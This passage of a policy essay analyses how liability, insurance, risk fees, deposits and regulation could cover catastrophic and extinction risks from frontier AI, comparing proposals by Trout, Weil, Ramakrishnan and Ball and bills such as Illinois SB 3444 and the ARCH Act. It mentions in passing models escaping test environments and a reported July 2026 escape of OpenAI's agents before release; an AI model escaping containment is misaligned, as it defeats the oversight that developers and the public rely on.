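Geistfeld objects that under strict liability the public would pay twice for insurance against many of the same injuries. If strict liability prevented $30 million of injuries a year but added $50 million a year to the cost of insurance, the public would be $20 million a year worse off.

This is a reason not to make every AI company insure against every kind of injury, but it is a weaker objection to Trout's plan, which limits strict liability to catastrophes. Health insurance would pay some of the hospital bills after a disaster, but it would not replace the earnings of the dead or rebuild a power grid. The duplicated coverage would cost little compared with the losses that no other policy covered.

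### When every customer claims at once

An insurer can promise far more than it owns because its customers seldom all claim in the same year. Suppose it covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, it expects to pay $100 million a year and will almost never pay more than $130 million. But if all 10,000 use the same AI model and a single fault causes every loss, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average yearly payout is the same, but the insurer now needs $10 billion in reserve.

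AI losses are becoming more likely to hit many businesses at once, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business use. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims from a fault in a widely used model. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found no product that covered losses caused by a shared model across many insured businesses.

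Making the developer exclusively liable would help insurers, who would face one large claim with a known maximum instead of thousands of separate ones. It would not help if several developers had made the same mistake, such as relying on the same flawed safety test, because the members of a mutual insurer would then all need money from one another at once.

Many insurers have responded by refusing to cover the risk. In 2025 AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard company policies. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no plans yet to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes the standard wording for most American commercial insurers, issued optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability policies.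 By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

Cyber insurers have begun to cover AI explicitly, though often for small amounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million policy that might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. The largest developers want billions of dollars in cover. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the head of the AI insurer Testudo said that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth", and Munich Re, one of the world's biggest insurers, offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models.

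These exclusions do not show that compulsory insurance would fail. American property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents too, because the Price-Anderson Act provides separate cover. However, a law that required developers to buy insurance but let insurers keep their exclusions would leave AI catastrophes uninsured.

### Which disasters each design would pay for

At $10 million a life, the designs compare as follows. Friedman's proposal and the 2026 plan do not fix an amount, so the sums for those two are invented:

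| Design | Money available | 100 deaths ($1 billion) | 1 million deaths ($10 trillion) | Collapse of the legal system | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's compulsory policy | $2 billion | All | 0.02% | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| A pool like the nuclear one | $16.3 billion | All | 0.16% | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| Mutual with catastrophe bonds | $50 billion | All | 0.5% | Perhaps the bond money | Nothing |
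| Shared residual liability | $1 trillion | All | 10% | Probably nothing | Nothing |

Catastrophe bonds might do slightly better if the courts closed, because a trust in another country could pay out once an event was measured, without waiting for a judgment. This would still require working banks and someone able to confirm what had happened.

None of the designs pays out after extinction, so they can reduce that risk only through precautions that people take for other reasons. Suppose an insurer would lose $2 billion in an AI attack on hospitals, which has a 1% chance of happening. It could require the developer to isolate its agents better, or pay for backup systems at the hospitals. If each measure would halve the insurer's expected loss, each is worth $10 million to it. But better isolation might also halve a 1 in a million chance of extinction, which would be worth another $40 billion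 to everyone alive. The insurer gains nothing from that extra benefit, so it will choose whichever measure is cheaper.

Insurance could also increase the risk of extinction by helping the AI industry grow. Congress limited nuclear liability so that companies would build reactors, and Trout and colleagues present insurance as a way to give businesses the confidence to adopt AI agents. If cover attracted customers and investors who would otherwise have stayed away, developers could afford to build more powerful systems sooner. The risk would then fall only if the insurers' precautions reduced it by more than the extra development raised it.

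## Fees charged for the risk before any harm occurs

Insurance premiums leave out the risk of extinction because an insurer charges only for losses it might have to pay. A government could charge developers a fee for that risk at the time they take it. It could then collect the money without a claimant, a court or an accident, while the developer can still pay.

In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that a developer who risks everyone's lives should pay everyone in advance, since nobody would be left to compensate afterwards. If the risk of extinction is 1 in 10 million and a life is valued at $10 million, each living person would get $1.

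Soares meant this as a principle and agreed with a reader that it was underspecified. Another reader pointed out that people would demand different prices to accept the same risk. Someone rich enough might refuse any sum, so a developer that needed everybody's consent could never start. A government can avoid this problem by setting one price without asking for consent, as it does when it taxes pollution.

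### Trout's indemnity programme

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability. In the 2024 paper in which he criticised Weil's punitive damages, Trout proposed that the government provide one to AI developers and make them pay for it. His AI Disaster Insurance Program would work like this:

1. Every developer that trains a model above a certain "effective compute" must join. Effective compute is the number of calculations used in training, multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms, so a developer can't get under the threshold just by finding a more efficient method.
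2. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security puts a price on each kind of disaster.
3. Every year or so, the government surveys experts, including the developers, on how likely each disaster is. A developer that skipped the latest survey may not train a frontier model until it has taken part in another.
4. The answers determine a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey. The developer pays for each training run, according to its effective compute.
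5. Some of the revenue pays for safety research.

Trout wants the fee to follow the risk, unlike what nuclear operators pay for their indemnities.

He also argues that the government is exposed to these disasters whether or not it charges a fee, because it can't credibly promise to leave the victims without help. Trout and colleagues add that a government that commits itself in advance can ask for something in return, and that the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest net revenue.

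### What a training run would cost

The fee for each kind of disaster is its probability multiplied by its price. At $80 quadrillion, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction costs $8 billion per run:

| Chance that the run causes extinction | Fee |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $80 million |
| 1 in 100 million | $800 million |
| 1 in 10 million | $8 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $80 trillion |

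A tenfold disagreement about the probability therefore leads to a tenfold disagreement about the fee. If the true risk is 1 in 10 million, a fee based on an estimate of 1 in 100 million is $7.2 billion too low. A fee based on an estimate of 1 in a million is $72 billion too high, which could stop a worthwhile training run.

The fee depends just as much on the dollar value placed on the world. One of Soares's readers took a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse by 2100, valued the world at 20 years of its economic output, and spread the expected loss over 77 years. The industry would owe about $100 billion a year. If the world is valued at $80 quadrillion instead, the same calculation gives nearly $4 trillion a year.

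The last row of the table shows an advantage of the fee over punitive damages. An $80 trillion fee due in advance stops the run, while an $80 trillion court award after a near miss would only bankrupt the company. The fee also doesn't depend on how often small accidents happen, so the developer gains nothing by preventing only those. But the developer does gain by persuading the experts that its system is safe, which it could do either by fixing a problem or by hiding the alarming test result that revealed it.

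The government would have to require the fee to be paid in cash. Otherwise, as the same reader pointed out, a company could offer humanity a slightly larger share of whatever its future AI creates, which would cost the company nothing now.

### Scoring answers that nobody can check

The usual way to get honest forecasts is to wait for the outcome and pay people for accuracy. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) explains that this fails for a global catastrophe because experts don't care about a reward they would receive after one. An expert who can collect only if the catastrophe doesn't happen earns the most by reporting zero risk.

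Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum instead. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, designed it for questions whose true answer nobody can look up. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

score = ln (actual share / average predicted share)

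The average is a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together instead of adding them. People also earn a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

Suppose the government asks 100 experts whether a training run has more than a 1 in 10 million chance of causing extinction. Forty believe that it does, and they predict that 50% of the group will say yes. The other 60 believe that it doesn't, and they predict that 20% will say yes. If everyone is honest, the scores are:

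| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 29% | +0.3 |
| No | 60% | 66% | −0.1 |

"Yes" loses the vote but gets the higher score. An expert who believes the answer is no still has a reason to say so, because she answers before seeing the results. She expects 80% of the group to agree with her, and she knows that people who disagree expect a smaller share to answer "no". She therefore expects the group's average prediction to fall below 80%, making "no" more common than the group predicted. An expert who believes "yes" reasons the same way about "yes". Each thinks her honest answer is the one most likely to score well, though one of them will be wrong.

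This depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) cites a good deal of experimental evidence that they do.

The scores can sometimes identify the correct answer when the majority is wrong. *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) describes a survey that asked Americans whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The group predicted that 23% would say no, but 33% did, so the correct answer had the higher score. The people who knew the answer also knew that most others would get it wrong, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about whether an AI system will kill everyone.

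Another difficulty, which Lehmann notes, is that the serum works only with a fixed list of answers, so Trout's survey would have to offer ranges. A range such as "between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million" would cover fees from $8 billion to $80 billion.

### What an honest equilibrium guarantees

Prelec proved that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that if you expect everyone else to be honest, you get the best average score by being honest too. The proof assumes a very large group of people who start from the same beliefs and care only about their scores.

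It doesn't guarantee that people will end up in that equilibrium. If all 100 experts agree to say "no" and to predict that everyone will say "no", each answer scores ln(100% / 100%), which is zero. The full scoring system is zero-sum, so the average score is also zero when everybody is honest. The experts would lose nothing on average, and the developers would pay lower fees. The scores would also stay the same if every expert swapped "yes" and "no" in both the answers and the predictions, because the formula uses only what people wrote down.

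Trout would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers, and forbid participants from polling the experts themselves just before the survey. These rules might prevent an explicit deal, but people can settle on the same answer without one. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studied similar schemes and showed that people may coordinate on something easy to observe and skip the harder work of evaluation. In a survey on AI risk, they might base their answers on the size of the training run or the company's reputation. The paper proposes having trusted evaluators check some of the answers, which nobody can do for extinction.

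Honest answers can still be wrong. If every expert thinks the risk is a tenth of what it really is, the fee will be a tenth of what it should be, and no later result will correct it.

Developers also have a reason to understate the risk, because a lower fee may be worth more to them than a high score. Suppose that the fee follows the average estimate of 100 respondents, who all think the risk is 1 in 10 million. A developer that answers "zero" lowers the average by 1% and saves $80 million, so the reward for honesty would have to exceed that saving. Trout suggests making the rewards much larger or leaving a developer's answer out of the calculation of its own fee.

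Leaving the answer out is much cheaper, but then a developer can raise its rivals' fees by exaggerating the risk. Trout relies on this rivalry to break up any agreement to understate the risk, but exaggerated answers are dishonest too. Leaving the answer out also discards what the developer knows about its own system, which was one of the main reasons to survey developers. To get that information, the government would have to inspect the developer's tests, and Trout proposed the survey partly as a cheaper alternative to inspection.

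He would make sure most respondents were independent experts with no conflict of interest. But Lehmann points out that mechanisms like this one don't cover people who care what the government does with their answers, and most experts on AI risk surely do. An expert who thought companies should stop could answer "1 in 1,000" and hope for a fee that nobody could pay.

The experimental evidence is thin. In one of Weaver and Prelec's tests, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised. The researchers had made up a third of the items. Some participants were told that the scoring rewarded honesty and that the top third of scorers would win $25. They claimed to recognise fewer of the made-up items, even when they also received 10 cents for every item they claimed to know.

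Trout thinks such results fit the theory but wants more tests. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of these mechanisms, found the evidence sparse and weak, and concluded that governments should not use them yet. Most tests of the serum told people that honest answers would be rewarded without explaining why, so they mainly show that people believe researchers. A developer with $80 million at stake would pay someone to study the formula. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, however, participants were not told that honesty would be rewarded and still became more accurate as they saw their scores.

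Lehmann thinks simpler mechanisms may be easier to test and use. One pays people for predicting the median forecast of another group. In a trial with 1,284 people, those who tried to predict superforecasters' forecasts were about as accurate as those whose pay depended on the real outcome. This rule would be easy for a government to explain, but the fee would depend on whose forecasts the government asked people to predict. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert's estimate of extinction risk was more than seven times the median superforecaster's.

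### Turning the fees into safety research

Safety research is hard to fund because a developer's competitors can use the results without paying. Trout would therefore add public money to developers' contributions through quadratic funding, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million and no subsidy. If four developers give $1 million each, it gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which $12 million is public money. The subsidy is largest for research that many developers want, and under standard economic assumptions this produces the optimal amount of such research.

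The method is easy to abuse. A developer that secretly divided its $4 million among four subsidiaries would collect the same $12 million. Five developers could also each give $1 million to their own pet project and $1 million to each of the other four. Each developer would spend $5 million, and its own project would receive $25 million.

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software in this way, checks projects by hand before letting them in. According to *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025), Gitcoin usually gives out a fixed subsidy of $50,000 to $200,000 per round. Trout thinks his scheme would need very little checking, because developers would back whatever research lowered their fees. This is plausible if the fees reflect the real risk, but if they reflect experts' impressions, developers will prefer research that reassures the experts. A government distributing billions of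 dollars should check projects at least as carefully as Gitcoin does.

### Weil's case against taxing AI risk

Trout concedes in a footnote that governments, too, are judgment-proof against existential risks. Suppose a run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, which would cost $10 trillion, and a 1 in 10 million chance of causing extinction. The fee is $1 billion for the first risk and $8 billion for the second. The $1 billion buys a promise that survivors might be able to collect on, if the government could find the money. The $8 billion compensates no one, because extinction would leave no survivors. It is a Pigouvian tax, meaning a tax equal to the harm an activity is expected to do to others, and Trout accepts that description of his scheme.

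Weil used to campaign for a carbon tax and likes Pigouvian taxes in general, but he told Filan that AI differs from climate change in two ways. Every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, whoever emits it, so a government can tax emissions by the ton, but a person harmed by climate change can't show whose emissions were responsible. With AI, the victim can often identify the system that hurt her, but the government has no comparable unit of risk to tax. If it taxed models by size, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one with a model of the same size.

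Suppose two developers train models of the same size, each with a 1 in 10 million risk of catastrophe, and one then does safety work that cuts its risk to 1 in 100 million. If the government charged each developer for its own risk, the careful one would pay $800 million and the other $8 billion. A tax on model size that raised the same total would charge each of them $4.4 billion, so the safety work would save the careful developer nothing.

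The survey could make individualised fees possible, which is the best answer to Weil. Trout mentions such fees, but his sample question covers only "an AI trained on compute x". The government would have to ask about particular companies and their safety plans. Five developers and ten kinds of disaster would require 50 questions, and independent experts may know little about each company's plans. A fee per training run also doesn't reflect how carefully the developer handles the finished model, unless the government charges again at release.

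Weil also replies that if a government could measure the risk perfectly in advance, it could simply decide whether to allow the system. He grants that a tax might still be useful when nobody is sure how large the benefits are. He would rather wait for a failure, because a jury would then know more about the system than anyone did beforehand.

That is an advantage only if a failure occurs before the catastrophe. As Weil argues, every programme for reducing AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on an estimate of the risk. His punitive damages require the same estimate as Trout's fee. If a system gives no warning before a catastrophe, no court will ever make the more accurate award, so a rough fee seems better.

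Trout has since turned to compulsory private insurance, because he regards insurance as a mature industry that governments know how to regulate. He writes that the alternatives "seem to be trying to reinvent the wheel". But his newer plan leaves out extinction, which accounts for most of the fee in the example.

### Deposits instead of fees

A government could also ask for a deposit. Under a performance bond, a company puts up money before it starts risky work, gets it back if the work goes well, and loses it otherwise. (The catastrophe bonds that AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends are different, because they put investors' money at risk instead of the developer's.)

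If a developer deposits $100 billion before a run with a 1 in 10 million chance of causing extinction, the threat of losing the deposit adds only $10,000 to its expected costs. Even that figure is too high, because the owners would have no use for the money after extinction. The developer's main cost is the money it could have earned on the deposit. At 5%, that is $5 billion a year, however safe the system is. To match the $8 billion fee, the government would have to hold $160 billion for a year. An extinction bond is therefore a fee paid in lost earnings, and the government needs the same estimate of risk to set the deposit as it would to set a fee directly.

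It is also hard to say when the developer should get the deposit back. A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of safety, since a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone each year would get through ten years without doing so about 90% of the time. The danger from a particular model ends only when nobody can run it, so the government might return the deposit once an inspector had confirmed that the developer had deleted every copy. If the developer has published the model, or someone has stolen it, people may always be able to run it.

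A bond would be more useful if the developer could lose it for something short of a catastrophe, such as letting a model escape from a test environment or concealing an incident. The government would already hold the money, so it could keep it even if the developer went bankrupt, and a developer that kept to the terms would get everything back. But developers would again have a reason to hide their failures, and someone would have to write the terms and check that developers met them.

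## Liability compared with regulation, and what legislatures have proposed

A deposit protects people only if somebody writes its terms and checks that the developer follows them. That is much of a safety regulator's job, and a regulator could do it without taking a deposit. Economists have long asked when to regulate a dangerous activity and when to leave it to lawsuits, and they usually start with a test that Shavell proposed.

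### Shavell's test

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which a law journal published in 1984, Shavell named four things that the choice depends on:

- whether the government or the people running the activity know more about its risks
- whether those people could pay for all the harm they might do
- whether they might escape a lawsuit
- what each system costs to run

He thought societies had mostly chosen sensibly by these standards. They leave typical accidents mainly to liability and directly restrict activities that seriously endanger health or the environment.

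A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the first three into a formula. As in Shavell's model of judgment-proof companies, x is what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, h the harm and y the company's assets. The new term is q, the chance that anyone sues after an accident. Under liability, the company minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

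where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If q is 1 and the assets cover the harm, the company takes the right amount of care. If q is zero, everything after the x disappears and the company spends nothing.

A regulator can require care even if nobody could ever sue. But Shavell assumes that the regulator can't tell the more dangerous companies from the safer ones, so it sets one standard for all of them, based on the average risk.

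Suppose three developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The disasters would cost $10 billion, $50 billion and $150 billion. A developer can reduce its chance to 0.5% with basic measures that cost $100 million, or to 0.3% with a full set that costs $300 million. The table adds the cost of care to the expected harm, in millions of dollars:

| Rule | $10 billion disaster | $50 billion disaster | $150 billion disaster | Total |
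|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal care | No measures: 100 | Basic: 350 | Full: 750 | 1,200 |
| One standard for all | Basic: 150 | Basic: 350 | Basic: 850 | 1,350 |
| Liability, if each can pay $60 billion | No measures: 100 | Basic: 350 | Basic: 850 | 1,300 |
| Liability, if each can pay $15 billion | No measures: 100 | No measures: 500 | No measures: 1,500 | 2,100 |
| Liability, if nobody can sue | No measures: 100 | No measures: 500 | No measures: 1,500 | 2,100 |

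When the developers can pay $60 billion, liability does slightly better than regulation, because it lets the safest developer skip measures that cost more than they are worth to anyone. When they can pay only $15 billion, or when nobody can sue, regulation does much better.

Shavell found that it is often best to use both liability and regulation. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of a lawsuit makes the more dangerous companies do more than the standard requires. But if the probability of a lawsuit (q) or the company's assets (y) are low enough, no company does more than the standard requires, so the regulator should set the same standard as if liability didn't exist.

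### Applying the test to extinction

Two of Shavell's questions are easy to answer in the case of extinction. No developer could pay for the harm, and the probability of a lawsuit, q, would be zero because nobody would be left to sue.

The best argument for liability is normally that developers know more about their own systems than officials could. That is usually true, but the knowledge helps only if developers have a reason to act on it, and liability can't give them one when a catastrophe would leave no one able to sue. A government may also know things that developers don't, such as how close terrorists are to making a pathogen, and it can compare test results that competing companies hide from one another.

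Liability is also normally cheaper to run, because courts cost nothing until somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. For extinction this saving is worthless, since the lawsuit would never happen. If extinction is valued as a loss of $80 quadrillion, spending $500 million a year to regulate the whole frontier industry would be worthwhile if it reduced the annual risk of extinction by 1 in 160 million. Nobody could measure such a small reduction, but the cost of inspectors is not a good reason to avoid regulation.

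The test therefore favours regulation for extinction, on the assumption that the regulator knows what the precautions achieve. If the basic measures in the example turned out to be useless, the three developers would spend $300 million on them and the total cost would rise to $2.4 billion, which is worse than having no rule.

### Which should come first

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue that tort law should have "an important, albeit subsidiary, role" in governing frontier AI. If they had to choose between tort law and regulation, they would probably choose regulation. They point out that damages can't make a company careful about harm larger than it can pay for, and that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms because they think such liability is unfair. Tort law also develops slowly, because cases take years and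 most settle.

They also worry about what economists call the winner's curse. Under liability, each developer decides for itself whether its system is safe enough to release, so the most optimistic developers tend to release first. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous systems, and each has an independent 20% chance of badly underestimating the danger and releasing its system. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 67%. A rule that applied to all five would not depend on their own estimates of the danger.

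Van der Merwe and colleagues still want tort law to fill the gap until regulation arrives, and to support regulation afterwards. Companies would find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. A developer that broke a safety rule would risk lawsuits from victims as well as fines, because courts treat such a breach as strong evidence of negligence.

Weil replied that this gets the order wrong, because a regulator has to know which precautions to require. Officials know how to keep a nuclear plant safe, but he thinks no rules short of a worldwide ban on AI above some level of capability would make arbitrarily capable AI safe. A developer that has to pay for harm has a reason to look for precautions nobody has invented yet. When a rule is clearly worth its cost, he expects that a developer facing liability would probably take the same precautions without it.

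Weil's point about inventing precautions is good. The claim that developers would follow sensible rules anyway is much weaker for extinction, because a precaution that prevents only extinction saves a developer nothing in damages. Without punitive damages for near misses, Weil's main proposal does not cover extinction, the harm that worries him most.

A regulator can also be useful without knowing which precautions work. It could require developers to test for particular dangers, show the results to outsiders and wait for an answer before going ahead. It would still have to decide which results count as bad, but it could do that after seeing them.

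### The limits Weil accepts

Besides systems that give no warning, Weil lists several problems that liability can't solve alone, including racing between developers. He imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead and releases something harmful. Meta's decision contributed to the harm, but no court would hold Meta liable for such an indirect effect. He therefore thinks there may be a case for directly regulating the publication of models.

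Developers have too little reason to pay for safety research because their competitors can use the results. Weil suggests prizes, subsidies and government research.

Liability in one country also gives developers a reason to move to another. A treaty under which the United States and China enforced each other's tort judgments would help a great deal, but Weil doubts that it is feasible. If a government took over the development of AI, private lawsuits would start to lose their effect, as would most regulation, he adds, because the government would be regulating itself. A company may also be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its models, however much it would owe afterwards.

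Weil treats these as gaps for other policies to fill. That seems right for research, since a subsidy can easily coexist with liability. Racing is harder to treat as a side issue, because if developers take most of their risks for fear of falling behind, a policy that slows all of them at once may reduce risk more than one that charges each separately.

### Why a developer may prefer not to know

In his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan raises a different objection, that liability can discourage developers from finding out how dangerous their systems are. A company that investigates a risk can cite the investigation in court as evidence of care. But its records may also help victims prove that the system caused their injuries and that the company knew about the danger, and proof of that knowledge can lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic substances have long had the same reason not to test them.

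Here is an example with invented numbers. A system has a 1% chance of causing a $500 million accident. If the developer never looks into it, the victims will have only a 50% chance of proving their case, so the developer expects to pay $2.5 million. If it does look, it can halve the chance of the accident but not remove it. The victims would then be sure to win, using the developer's own records, and the jury would add $1 billion in punitive damages:

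| | Chance of accident | Chance the victims win | Award | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't investigate | 1% | 50% | $500 million | $2.5 million |
| Investigates | 0.5% | 100% | $1.5 billion | $7.5 million |

Investigating makes everyone safer but triples what the developer expects to pay. The result would be different if the investigation allowed the developer to fix the fault completely, or if the jury gave the developer credit for trying.

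Under strict liability, victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove that a particular AI system caused the harm. Ramakrishnan describes a developer choosing between publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and keeping them on its own servers. The servers can keep logs, which would help the victims of a cyberattack show which model the attacker used. Publishing the weights is riskier for the public, but it also makes an attack harder to trace to the developer's model. Under negligence, a jury could at least hold the riskier choice against the developer.

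This problem is worse for AI than for most products. Regulators can demand tests of cars and chemicals, while much of the expertise on frontier AI is inside the companies that build it. If those companies stop investigating their systems, there may be nobody else who can.

The objection also applies to Weil's punitive damages, which would make it more expensive for a developer to hold evidence of a catastrophic risk. He has a partial defence, because a jury that asked what the developer should have known would not excuse it for avoiding an obvious test. But a jury can't easily work out what an unusual test would have found if nobody ran it, and unusual tests may be the ones that matter for poorly understood dangers.

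Ramakrishnan also worries about what a company does after it has caused a disaster but before a court has ruled. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion expects to owe $30 billion, which would leave its owners with nothing. A rushed release has a 30% chance of earning $40 billion, enough to pay the victims and leave the owners $30 billion. The release is therefore worth an expected $9 billion to the owners, and they lose nothing more if it fails and causes a second disaster.

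A legislature could reduce some of these problems. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against a developer that injured someone and hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and report the injury, or hadn't hired independent investigators. He also suggests making directors personally liable after a catastrophe if their company hadn't hired such investigators or had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used. He doubts that these penalties would be enough. They would also do nothing about extinction, because each depends on somebody winning a lawsuit.

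He therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give officials or independent experts the power to check. In September 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. He now says that understanding of AI safety is still at an early stage, but that highly dangerous capabilities have begun to appear.

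### Less liability in return for certified safety

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has written with Ramakrishnan on AI regulation, proposes that the government license private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Joining would be voluntary. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models.

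Waiving liability in exchange for certification could greatly benefit the public where the risk is extinction, because liability adds no protection against it. Suppose certification halved a 1 in a million chance of extinction, a reduction worth $40 billion in total to everyone alive, while the loss of liability added $1 billion to the expected harm from smaller accidents. The world would be $39 billion better off.

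This approach depends on certification requiring adequate safety standards. The private organisations would compete for customers, and developers would prefer the one with the least demanding standards, so the government would have to be willing to revoke the organisations' licences. Protecting certified developers from liability would also block some lawsuits that might have shown that a standard wasn't working.

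Van der Merwe and colleagues think conditional protection of this kind might balance innovation and safety, but they are wary of it. Once a developer has met the conditions, it has less reason to do more, so the industry could get stuck with the practices that were current when the standard was written. They reject unconditional protection, like the kind online platforms have for what their users post. Ball's plan would be safer if certificates expired quickly and each renewal used a new standard.

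### The liability bills

Legislatures have moved in both directions, with some bills making it easier to sue AI developers and others making it harder:

| Proposal | Harm covered | Fault required | Who may sue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, by certain routes | Intent or recklessness, if the developer has met the bill's conditions | Victims | Sent back to the Assignments committee in May 2026 |
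| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Physical, financial, reputational and psychological injury, and property damage | Carelessness, or none if the product is defective and unreasonably dangerous | Victims, and federal and state attorneys general | Introduced in September 2025 |
| ARCH Act (model state bill) | 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or $1 billion of property damage | None | Victims and the state attorney general | Published in July 2026 |
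| European Union directive | Death, injury, and damage to private property and data | None, but the product must be defective | Individuals, including heirs | Due in national law by 9 December 2026 |

The Illinois bill SB 3444, an OpenAI initiative according to Cutinello in The Daily Line, would protect AI developers from liability for a "critical harm". Such a harm must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI acting, without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Under the bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would be protected only if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and published a report on the model when releasing it.

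These conditions require much less than Ball's certificate does. The developer writes its own protocol, and nobody has to approve it. The developer can skip both documents if it doesn't reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. The bill is also unclear about a model that escapes before its release, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, because the developer would not yet have had to publish the report.

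The ARCH Act, short for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, is nearly the opposite. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wrote it for state legislatures to adopt. It declares that developing frontier AI is abnormally dangerous, so that developers are strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Both bills have a threshold of 100 deaths, and their effects there are odd. Suppose that courts award $10 million a life, that nobody else is hurt, and that ordinary negligence law applies unless one of the bills changes it:

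| Rule | Careless developer, 99 deaths | Careless developer, 100 deaths | Careful developer, 99 deaths | Careful developer, 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence alone | $990 million | $1 billion | $0 | $0 |
| SB 3444, conditions met | $990 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| ARCH Act | $990 million | $1 billion | $0 | $1 billion |

Under SB 3444, a developer that was careless but not reckless would save $990 million if one more person died. There seems to be little reason to forgive carelessness only when it kills many people. Liability is usually limited so that companies can buy insurance up to a known amount, as nuclear operators do, but SB 3444 would not require developers to buy any. The bill would also reward ignorance in the way Ramakrishnan describes, because a developer that never found the danger is less likely to look reckless.

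The ARCH Act's threshold is easier to defend because it limits strict liability to the harms for which people most want it. But it excludes most near misses. A fault that killed five people and could have killed millions would remain under ordinary tort law, and the Act doesn't provide for punitive damages. It also doesn't require insurance, so it leaves the judgment-proof problem unsolved.

The Act does extend liability in other ways. A victim could recover full damages from any frontier developer whose work on the model contributed to the harm, and that developer would then have to collect from the others. Developers that publish a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. They could not use contracts to shift liability to their business customers. Those customers would be exempt from strict liability, though victims could still sue them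 for negligence.

Extinction would leave nobody to bring a claim under the ARCH Act, but the state attorney general might be able to act earlier. The Act lets the attorney general seek court orders and civil penalties, usually up to $5 million per violation. But it doesn't forbid anything. It makes developers liable for catastrophic harm "caused by" their models, so a judge could reasonably conclude there is no violation until the harm has happened. A legislature that wanted to prevent extinction should add a duty that a developer can breach before any harm occurs, such as a duty not to run a system that has failed a stated test.

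The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue AI developers along the lines of product liability. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so it would cover small accidents, including some near misses. That makes it more useful than the ARCH Act to anyone who hopes frequent small cases will make developers careful. An injured claimant or a government would still have to bring the case, and the developer would not be liable for the catastrophe that didn't happen. Unless enacted, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

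### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has gone further than Congress. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely. It can also presume a defect if the company refuses to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence.

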